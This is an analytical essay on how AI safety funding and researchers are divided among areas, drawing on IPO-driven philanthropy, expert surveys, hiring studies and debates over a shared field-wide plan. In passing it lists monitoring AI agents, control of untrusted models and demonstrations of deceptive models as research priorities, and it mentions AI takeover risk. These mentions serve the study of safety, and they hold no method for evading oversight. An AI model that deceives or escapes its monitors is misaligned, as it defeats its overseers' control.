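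Small donors can start projects that larger donors later fund. In August 2023, four people with small grantmaking budgets gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million. Even in this case, expansion on that scale depended on the dominant funder. The post is an appeal for donations, and its examples are successes picked in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often small grants lead to large ones.

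### The expected money from AI company shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could lead to donations much larger than any of these sums. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Those shares were worth about $112 billion at the offer price, roughly 60 times the expected 2026 total for AI safety.

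Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares. That would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion, according to Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use. It said its safety and interpretability research would continue inside the company, and that the fund was meant for other kinds of giving.

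Berger's estimate of about $40 billion a year covers philanthropy for every cause. It is based on a forecast by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. By comparison, Fortune (2026) puts all US charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion.

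Even a small share of the $40 billion could greatly increase funding for AI safety. If 1% went to the field, the extra $400 million a year would raise the expected 2026 total by about a fifth, and 5% would more than double it. Both percentages are invented, and neither Anthropic pledge sets aside a published sum for AI safety.

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", about 0.1% of the stake's value. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

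Other causes will compete for the money. In July, Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to global health (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*), about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. Fortune describes a campaign against factory farming that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers hold dinners at AI companies.

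Coefficient Giving cites a possible wave of new donations as one reason to spend faster now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now can prepare them to use more money in two years. Coefficient also says staff time is the main limit on its own expansion. Unless the field can train people and start organisations much faster, a sudden increase in money may raise salaries and computing budgets more than the number of people working on neglected problems.

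### When company wealth pays for scrutiny of companies

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Part of the risk is financial, since an 80% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder asks how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another replied that money for AI safety might matter less after such a fall, which is true only if the danger from AI also falls.

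The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. A donor who owns AI shares can gain from alignment research that makes products more reliable, but may lose money if an inspector delays a release or Congress passes a strict law. Even if such donors never interfere, organisations that depend on them may avoid projects that could hurt their investments. Anthropic says its fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That prevents the company from using the fund to buy political influence, but it also prevents groups like the Center for AI Policy from getting money from it for lobbying. The new wealth may therefore widen the funding gap between research and advocacy.

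Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces these close ties between major donors, AI companies and the safety field back to the field's early years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study the risk of extinction from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to that organisation's lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor.

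A financial stake in AI does not always make a funder cautious. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI, yet Tallinn's fund supported the Center for AI Policy and backs proposals to restrict AI development. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

Some funders have adopted rules to limit the conflict. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures will give the equity they get from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies affected. The rule doesn't cover shares that Coefficient's donors hold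 themselves. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It still hoped to raise about $100 million in 2026, or roughly 5% of the year's expected total.

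## Expert judgement about neglected areas

Staff lists, paper counts and grant records show where effort goes now. Several organisations have asked people in the field where more is needed, and the answers depend a great deal on how they ask.

### A ranking of technical research

The most detailed of these surveys comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

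- Importance: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get its "promise", with a maximum of 25. An area that scores 4 on both gets 16, and one that scores 5 and 3 gets 15, so the formula slightly favours balanced areas.

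O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area. The ranking covers 76 areas and leaves out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The table gives a selection.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
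| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Access control for model weights | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Verifiable AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 49 | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 6–7 |
| Analysis of features and circuits (interpretability) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
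| Training with feedback from AI | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| How training algorithms search for a solution | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The bottom three all belong to the general theory of why neural networks learn.

Individual ranks mean little with so few raters. The top area's perfect importance score comes from only three people. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. The result for hidden capabilities is much more reliable, because 16 people rated that area and largely agreed. Averages can also hide disagreement. The 12 people who rated verifiable architectures, which aim to make safety provable, differed widely, with standard deviations of more than 1.6 points on both questions. Some specialists think very highly of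 the idea, even though it ranks 45th.

On the importance question, research that could prevent an accident with 200 deaths and research that could prevent human extinction can both earn the top score of 5, although extinction is millions of times worse. Respondents also had to assume that someone would implement the solutions, so their ratings leave out the deployment problem that Riggs worries about. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and policy research, so the survey cannot show whether enforcement needs more people. The closest area it covers to enforcement is verification built into hardware, one of the ten areas on which respondents disagreed most.

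A high score also doesn't show that an area is neglected, because nobody asked respondents how much effort each area already receives. The tractability question concerned extra money, but the importance question concerned the value of solving the whole problem, and $10 million might buy only a small part of the solution. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call dangerous-capability evaluations undercapitalised. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. But evaluations and benchmarks already received most of the recorded technical grant money in 2024. Evaluations may deserve even more, but the ranking alone can't show that.

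Most respondents were also rating their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues invited mainly people who had written the papers they picked as examples of each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but people who believe in their own work would be expected to give similar scores. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check for this bias. The bias has limits, though, since the three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave two of its areas an average importance of only 2.

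A category that drew little interest can appear to have a low rating when its data are missing. The 29 dropped areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They also include evaluations of AI that automates AI research, which has become much more pressing since early 2025.

### Importance and cost-effectiveness give different lists

In July 2026, a group that included the think tank RAND and the security company Irregular published *AI Security Priorities*. Fourteen workshop participants from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of each priority, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Their judgements produced separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities.

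In Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), the most cost-effective priorities are basics the field lacks, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important priorities tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A small charity should probably work from the cost-effectiveness list, while a government that can spend billions has more reason to start with the importance list.

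O'Brien and colleagues found the same tension in security research. Access control received one of the highest importance scores in the survey but ranked 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Its low rank therefore reflects the budget specified in the question as well as the merit of the work. For such areas, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years.

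Surveying more experts does not solve this problem if nobody asks them about costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which respondents see how the group answered and can revise their answers. The experts rated how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it, but did not assess whether any remedy would work. The study acknowledges that its priorities therefore rest on perceived danger. The next dollar may be better spent on a moderate risk with an easy fix than on a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

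### Shortages of people and shortages of attention

An area may lack staff because employers cannot fill their vacancies, or because nobody has created the jobs. Better training and more mentors can help fill vacancies. If the jobs don't exist, the area needs a founder or a funder who takes the problem seriously.

MATS Research, which runs the mentoring programme for new researchers, studied unfilled jobs in late 2025 by interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them, a shortage that more money does not quickly fix. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before quality drops, so organisations look for recruits who can already work alone. They rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire uses up supervision they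 can't spare.

The scarcest research skill was "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question and scope a project sensibly without constant guidance. In governance, employers wanted people who had worked in government and knew how agencies and Congress make decisions. *Survey results* (2025), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports similar answers from 38 leaders of organisations, who had trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI.

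These shortages limit how fast any plan could shift effort between areas. If a plan sent 50 new interpretability researchers into enforcement, they would need supervisors who understood inspections or government, and employers already struggle to find such people. AI agents may worsen the imbalance. MATS Research's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an agent has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

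The interviews also revealed a barrier to adopting safety methods inside AI companies. Research staff test new methods, but other engineers have to build them into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill those jobs from their existing engineering staff. Training more safety researchers may therefore do little to speed up adoption, even at a company that wants to adopt a method.

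MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and fewer of them covered governance than technical work. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, and it trains the kind of people the interviewees were discussing.

The larger limitation is that hiring surveys cover only problems that already have employers. Until someone starts inspections between leading AI companies, for example, no hiring manager can report a shortage of inspectors. Also, employers in a popular area with hundreds of junior applicants may report a desperate need for mentors even though the area isn't neglected.

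### A proposal to move researchers into buying time

One earlier proposal did give percentages. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from the 20% or so they thought were already doing it. Buying time meant delaying the arrival of very powerful AI to give researchers longer to solve alignment. Their examples included explaining the risks to staff at AI companies, publishing experiments that made abstract dangers concrete, and building evaluations that might persuade a developer to pause. They also wanted 20–40% of community-builders to work on buying time, up from about 10%.

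Larsen and colleagues arrived at these percentages by drawing on conversations with technical researchers, not from a count or a model. They assumed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 15 years away and that alignment would be hard. Their main argument was that a delay helps every alignment researcher at once. In a footnote, they roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality.

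Suppose, for illustration, that 240 of 300 researchers work directly on alignment and 60 on buying time. If one more person switches to buying time for a year, alignment loses one researcher-year of work. A delay of 1/240 of a year, about a day and a half, would make up for it. Once 90 people have switched and the split is even, only 150 researchers remain to use any extra time, so the next person must gain almost two and a half days. The easiest opportunities to buy time will probably also have been taken by then. An estimate for the first hour can therefore support moving some people, but it cannot show that the split should be even.

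Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher might then do more good by helping to delay powerful AI, which would give the best researchers more time, than by doing research. But they admitted that it was extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% of junior researchers would turn out to be exceptional. A rule that sends everyone else into outreach could therefore divert some people who would have become exceptional researchers. Larsen and colleagues also thought a delay would be especially useful just before powerful AI arrived, because the field would be larger and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as productive.

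Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that the world would be a lot worse if many people followed the advice. Like Ngo, Habryka feared that warnings about powerful AI make people want to build it, and that general worry about safety leads to bad rules. Campaigners are also tempted to exaggerate, and a community that spent most of its time persuading others might lose the ability to think clearly about the problem.

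Habryka nevertheless considered buying time one of the best uses of Habryka's own time, and thought some other capable people should do more of it. But Larsen and colleagues expected a median researcher to do solid work on buying time, while Habryka expected most such efforts to do harm. If Habryka was right, Larsen and colleagues needed to work out how to select people before proposing a percentage. One reader shared the worry about inexperienced people but answered that the field should not abandon strategy and policy, since success would depend on more than technical work.

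Larsen himself thought the best argument against the proposal was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one build powerful AI first. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful rivals, and preferred measures that would slow everyone.

It is hard to tell whether the field followed the advice. Many technical staff now work on evaluations, one of the proposal's main examples, but people build evaluations for many reasons besides buying time. A paper that demonstrates a danger could count as either alignment research or buying time.

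### Disagreement about the current division

Recommending a larger share for an area also depends on knowing its current share, and people in the field disagree widely about that. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals, and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work.

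Most of that gap comes from differing definitions. The commenter included work on supervising and understanding current models, arguing that many of its lessons will carry over to stronger models. Nguyen and Barnett counted such work as less direct, and later called their original title unnecessarily provocative. If a survey asks whether "alignment" needs more people, some respondents will picture a handful of theorists and others several hundred engineers, and the survey will combine their answers.

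AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) found that alignment researchers generally did not think current agendas covered the full range of plausible approaches. AE Studio promotes neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this finding. The respondents were also very good at predicting how their colleagues would rate different lines of research. They evidently knew the prevailing opinion well and may have repeated it, so fifty of their answers can contain much less independent evidence than fifty judgements formed separately.

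Expert surveys are less likely to identify neglected problems when they sample a single professional network. In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, sent a survey on AI safety to 54 experts, and 19 responded. The 54 worked at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Redwood's funder, Open Philanthropy. All the respondents were concerned about catastrophic risks. Such a group may know a great deal about its own work, but it is poorly placed to notice a problem that its employers and funders have all overlooked.

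O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys include a broader sample and a question about each respondent's field. Analysts could then compare specialists' ratings with those of outsiders. But if specialists rated their area much higher, analysts could not tell from the scores alone whether the reason was favouritism or better knowledge.

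## Arguments for and against one agreed plan

Surveys of experts and employers can miss a problem that nobody is responsible for. To catch such problems, Riggs proposes a public plan that people can check their work against. The plan would be comprehensive, meaning that finishing every step would make AI safe. It would also be short enough to remember, with more detail for readers who click on a step. People would debate it on a forum and replace it whenever someone offered a better one. Riggs compares it to a safety case, the argument engineers write to show that the parts of a complex system are safe together.

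Riggs does not set out the argument in numbered steps, but it rests on four premises:

1. Making AI safe requires several parts, and success in one cannot make up for the absence of another.
2. Without a common plan, people's separate choices leave some of those parts undone.
3. A public plan exposes the missing parts.
4. People and money move to fill a gap once it is visible.

### The door and the jigsaw puzzle

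Riggs imagines a craftsman who hears that a community centre is being built and spends months making a fine door for it. The building turns out to be an open-air pavilion, so the door is useless. Riggs fears that much AI safety work is like this.

The example illustrates wasted work better than it illustrates premise 2, because the pavilion isn't missing anything. The craftsman could also have easily avoided the mistake by checking the drawings, since someone had already decided against walls. Safe AI has no such drawings, and while a design is still open, making a door can be sensible even if the building probably won't have walls. Suppose the door costs $10,000, and opening a walled building without one would cost $100,000. The door is worth making if the chance of walls is above 10%, although a craftsman who follows that rule may end up throwing away most doors. Control research is a bit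 like this, since much of it will prove unnecessary if alignment turns out to be easy.

The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, used a jigsaw puzzle to argue against central direction of research. Several helpers have to finish a very large puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs every move, the group can do no more than that person could do alone. They work fastest around the same table, where each helper can see when another fits a piece and try what that makes possible. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in this way by reading each other's published results.

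On this view, the craftsman needed to see the building site but did not need orders. Polanyi's argument therefore supports part of what Riggs wants, a public display of everyone's work and how it fits together.

AI safety also differs from the puzzle in ways that help Riggs's case. Companies keep some of their safety work private, so other researchers can't see everything that has been done. Polanyi's scientists also choose problems by professional standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality. A procedure for counting chips in a data centre might be essential to a treaty but unoriginal. Polanyi would cut subsidies in areas that yield little scientific merit, which could leave such work without money. This supports premise 2 better than the door does, because it gives a reason why free choice would neglect some necessary work.

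Polanyi also assumed that scientists can judge the fields next to their own, so that overlapping expertise connects even distant fields such as astronomy and medicine. An interpretability researcher can probably judge work on control. But far fewer people can judge both a training method and an inspection clause, so there may be too little overlap to connect technical research with enforcement.

### Do visible gaps get filled?

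Premise 3 was tested in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published its plan and readers quickly began listing omissions. One complained that the plan did too little to stop researchers from sharing more efficient algorithms, which might let someone build dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another asked why one of the alternatives sketched alongside the main plan left out enhancing human intelligence. A third, who had worked on the project for months, suggested a variant that relied more on limiting the supply of computing power.

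Publishing the plan did expose weaknesses, as Riggs predicted, but readers disagreed about which omissions were flaws. The complaint about algorithms came from a critic who admitted to having only skimmed the plan. One reply was that stopping researchers from talking would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, so the omission could have been deliberate.

Most people will probably skim a plan at best. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expected people to reduce the plan to a few sentences, starting with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. This makes it hard for a plan to be both memorable and revealing, as Riggs wants. A plan that fits in a few sentences hides most of its gaps, and few people will read one long enough to show them. Riggs's extra layers of detail help only readers who click on them.

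The evidence for premise 4 is weaker. Riggs acknowledges that Karnofsky's 2022 post did not make the deployment problem a central area of work. Coefficient Giving's lists of gaps have also drawn too few promising applications. Riggs could answer that an agreed plan would have more influence than a blog post or a funder's list. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on getting people to agree on a plan, which is harder than publicizing one.

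An informal plan from 2024 is another test case. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective, describes it in three steps. The field would first gain time, mostly through voluntary commitments by companies. It would then develop AI systems that could help with research, and keep them aligned or under control. Finally, it would use these systems to develop technical and policy solutions. People put a lot of effort into the plan, but the third step got the least, and many hoped to improvise it.

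A reader objected that this was the plan of one group, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had worked to keep different plans going. But that group broadly agreed on a plan and still neglected its last step. Riggs could reply that the plan was mostly unwritten, so outsiders could not point to the weak step. The episode supports premise 2, at least for informal coordination, but does not settle premise 4.

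Slight evidence supports premise 4. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under the AI Futures Project's plan would take one to two years to get ready, and its author had recently recommended grants to groups working on that technology. The grants came before the plan was published, so its publication cannot have caused them, though the planning may have.

### Five objections

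Committing early could rule out an unintuitive idea that would have worked best. Riggs replies that if most people believe this, their plan should be to search widely, perhaps for two years, and then concentrate on whatever has done well. But good ideas may need longer than that. The second part of *Have we already lost?* reports that several ambitious technical research programmes from 2024 had not produced major results by 2026. A two-year rule might have ended them, and nobody yet knows whether that would have been wise. Mathematical models of research communities can help show how long such a search should last.

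One flawed plan could also lead the whole field into the same mistake. Riggs fully agrees and suggests identifying a plan's weakest points and reserving resources for alternatives. The 2024 plan shows how hard that is. It relied on companies' promises to stop scaling up their models if tests revealed certain dangers. According to *Have we already lost?*, most companies made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own.

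The plan also favoured Anthropic as a place to do research, and by the retrospective's estimate the company now has a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, most of the best researchers may share the error. Readers disputed the estimate, especially for governance and public opinion. It is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's 2025 list, in which Anthropic has 40 of the 604 active technical staff. For those 40 to outweigh the rest, each would have to count for about 14 people elsewhere. McAleese's figure for Anthropic is probably too low, but even if the company had 200 people, each would have to count for nearly three.

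A field can depend too heavily on one approach even without a central plan, as happened with the 2024 plan, which nobody had formally agreed to. A public version of that plan might have drawn attention to the weakness of voluntary promises, or it might equally have persuaded more people to rely on them.

Riggs concedes that retraining is costly, and enforcement has few people able to supervise newcomers. A plan could avoid some retraining by steering new recruits into enforcement and leaving everyone else in place. Suppose 5% of the field works on enforcement, and the field grows by 21% a year and loses nobody. If every recruit went into enforcement, its share would reach Riggs's 33% in just under two years. If half did, it would take about five years. If only a third did, the share would approach 33% but never reach it. Relying on recruits would therefore make the plan cheaper, but it may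 be too slow for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years.

Consensus may be impossible, and Riggs considers this one of the most compelling objections. Under the proposed solution, small groups would debate each disagreement, vote, and pass their conclusions upward. AI-Plans, a website where people submit and rate plans, is a discouraging precedent. When a reader of Riggs's post looked, only one plan had a score above zero. Voting can also pick a winner without persuading the losers, who would still control their own jobs and money.

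Finally, publishing an enforcement plan may help people evade it. Riggs would publish the general approach, such as controls on hardware, and keep the details secret. But outsiders can't find gaps in details they can't see, so secrecy weakens premise 3 in the area that Riggs most wants to strengthen. This matters less for treaties. Each government will want to understand the inspections before relying on them, so an inspection method that stops working once the other side understands it would be of little use.

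### Can a plan absorb every objection?

Riggs replies that people can revise a plan to meet most objections. They can make it more flexible if it is too rigid and add some diversity if it is too narrow.

In *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing*, the political scientist Wildavsky (1973) found a similar move in national economic planning. If planning means any attempt to reach a goal, nearly everyone is always planning and no failure can count against it, so planning becomes a "self-protecting hypothesis". He preferred to judge planning by how far it controlled later events, and argued that a plan has practical effect only if it guides decisions about resources.

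An agreed plan to pursue many different approaches to AI safety would give no funder a reason to change a grant, because a field could satisfy it with 5% of its people on enforcement or with 33%. A plan could guide funders' decisions if it set requirements they could break, such as having at least ten approaches with five full-time researchers each and giving no approach more than a fifth of the money.

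A plan can therefore prescribe diversity and still direct people, as long as it rules something out. But any plan that restricts people more than slightly is open to the earlier objections. A cap of one-fifth might leave the best approach with too few resources, and someone has to decide whether two similar projects count as one approach or two. Riggs's two-year search would also require people to agree on who picks the winners and what happens to everyone else.

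Wildavsky thought that planners need to know what each action will cause, including its effects in other areas, because a mistake about one step carries over into the next. He thought they also need the power to make people act differently, since people disagree about goals. AI safety is short of both knowledge and power. Nobody knows how reliably better evaluations lead to better laws, and no forum vote can make a company move its engineers. But Wildavsky's verdict that planning "fails everywhere it has been tried" concerned attempts to direct whole economies, and dividing a thousand or so people among research areas is a much smaller task.

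Another way to protect a plan is to insist that critics offer a better one. Riggs would like them to, but also welcomes people who can only point out problems. Mowshowitz similarly tells readers who think the United States or China would never accept the AI Futures Project's plan to find an alternative. That is a fair way to choose between plans, but critics who show that a plan will fail do not have to design another one. People can also always go on choosing for themselves what to work on, so an agreed plan has to do better than that as well as better than other plans.

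Astral Codex Ten argues for publishing complete plans in a way that avoids most of these difficulties. Voters can use a published plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, they can ask whether the proposal would lead to a better outcome than the plan. The post also draws on the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Neither use requires consensus or control over researchers, and several groups can each publish a plan, but neither use settles how many people should work on enforcement.

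### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky rejects premise 1 in its strict form. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (June 2023), Karnofsky argues that people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and must reach several goals that would not otherwise be met, as when starting a company. Karnofsky thinks AI is different, and sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Karnofsky thinks the field instead needs a playbook, a set of actions that each improve the odds even if people neglect the others.

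| Play | A small success | A large success | A main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | One convincing demonstration of a deceptive model | A cheap method that works far beyond human ability | AI may improve too fast for early methods to help |
| Standards and monitoring | Several companies adopt an imperfect voluntary standard | Governments make it law and enforce it abroad | Careful companies slow down and others overtake them |
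| A successful, careful AI company | It pays for safety work and sets practices that others copy | It gains a lead of several months and uses it for automated safety research | Outsiders cannot be sure of its leaders |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes difficult and unreliable | A secure environment contains some misaligned systems | Protection against theft may be hopeless |

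Some invented numbers illustrate how much this disagreement matters. If success requires five steps that each have an 80% chance, the chance of completing all five is 33%, and skipping one reduces it to zero. But if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is already 30%, and each of four plays removes a tenth of the remaining risk, together they raise the chance to 54%, and neglecting one lowers it only to 49%. Finding a missing step is urgent in the first case, while in the second people can reasonably choose the play that suits them best, which is Karnofsky's advice to most people.

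Reactions to the AI Futures Project's plan focused on the same question. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and called it a good plan. Mowshowitz agrees that a plan will involve some unlikely events but thinks it should not depend on too many specific ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped write the plan, believes it would still do good if governments carried it out partially or badly. If so, the plan works partly as a playbook, although it is written as a single story.

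The four plays partly depend on one another. Karnofsky expects a clear demonstration of deception to strengthen the case for standards, and expects standards to push companies to invest in alignment. A standard that requires proof of alignment also depends on researchers who can supply it. Neglecting one play could therefore weaken the others.

Personal fit is also an imperfect guide, because the division it produces depends on who has already joined. If most newcomers have degrees in machine learning, following their strengths will take most of them into technical research, even if enforcement needs them more. Karnofsky partly allows for this by also considering which plays need more people. He wrote that standards and information security were getting little emphasis.

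Karnofsky discloses a conflict of interest over the third play, helping AI companies. Karnofsky's wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, and she owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky calls this play the trickiest on the list, with the greatest potential for harm. Critics of the safety field put that potential much higher. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have so far only accelerated it. If that is right, putting more people on some plays makes things worse.

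### When two camps want different things

An agreed plan also has to choose between different ideas of success. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark divides the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. The first camp tends to support voluntary commitments by companies, and the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but none of the heads of the leading US AI companies accepted Tegmark's invitation to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions.

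*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) responded with a less hostile division. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, when people can do so safely. Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible even if the race continues. The post argues that the two plans are not opposed, because someone who favours one can be glad that others work on the other. It also claims that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who place more hope in Plan 2 may think that extra money would do more good in Plan 1.

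The person who made the claim about funding gave no figures and was moving to work on Plan 1. But the reasoning is sound if extra money has diminishing returns. Suppose a donor thinks Plan 2 should get 90% of the money and Plan 1 10%, but the actual split is 97% to 3%. If the benefit from each plan grows with the logarithm of its funding, the donor should expect the next dollar to do about 3.6 times as much good in Plan 1 as in Plan 2.

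That calculation assumes that money for one plan does not harm the other, but a commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that the two trade off directly. People who aren't trying to stop the race may want their own, more careful side to run faster. Keeping a careful company at the frontier is one of Karnofsky's plays, but many supporters of Plan 1 would say it speeds up the race. They want the share of effort going to that company to be close to zero, so no single set of percentages can be right for both groups.

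A compromise could even be worse than no agreement. If the camps split a budget equally between helping that company stay ahead and campaigning for a law to stop it, each half would partly undo the other. Both camps might gain by moving some of the money to work they both value. Tools for inspecting data centres may be one example. Supporters of a ban need to see what developers are doing, and an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the 2025 statement, fearing that a ban would push development into secrecy, called transparency key to AI going well.

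Many people don't fit neatly into either camp. One of Tegmark's readers wanted to pursue global coordination and invest in safety in case coordination failed, but didn't want a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. Other readers feared that asking people to pick a side would harden disagreements that argument might still reduce. But people in the middle also want a particular division of effort, so taking a middle position doesn't remove the need to choose one.

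### Four strengths of steering

"Having a plan" can mean anything from publishing a list to giving orders, and the objections apply differently to each.

| Strength | What it involves | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared map | Publishing who works on what and which results others need | Public lists of safety organisations and their staff | Honest, up-to-date information |
| Public priorities | Ranking the gaps, while leaving people free to ignore the ranking | Coefficient Giving's list of gaps it would like to fill | Some agreement on goals |
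| Earmarked money | Reserving funds for one area | The UK's Alignment Project | A good estimate of what the area can use |
| Central assignment | Deciding who works on what | A company moving staff between its own teams | Power over jobs and knowledge of every area |

Riggs mainly asks for a shared map and public priorities, and hopes that people will respond to them. A shared map can serve both camps because it doesn't rank the gaps by importance, and it needs no retraining. But it can help evaders if it describes enforcement in too much detail. A ranking is more useful to someone choosing a career, but its writers have to decide what success means. Each camp could publish its own ranking.

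If nobody acts on the ranking, a funder can earmark money. Polanyi accepted a few large funders, provided they followed scientific opinion and backed the most promising scientists and subjects. A fixed share for enforcement would not meet that condition, because it would commit the money before anyone had applied. It could also be far more than the area can use. A third of the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 is about $617 million. At $500,000 per person, that would pay for more than 1,200 people in enforcement, more than the total number of people on McAleese's two lists.

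Nobody has the power to assign work across the whole field. Employers can assign it only to their own staff, and a dominant funder can come close to doing so for groups that depend on it. Polanyi's argument is also strongest against central assignment, because one director would have to understand the whole puzzle.

Ransohoff's *There should be 'general managers' for more of the world's important problems* proposes an option between public priorities and central assignment. A general manager is a founder-like person who feels responsible for a specific outcome and does whatever is needed to achieve it. A general manager for enforcement might recruit former arms inspectors, commission monitoring tools, and press governments to use them. The manager could not order anyone to join and would not need the whole field to agree on a plan.

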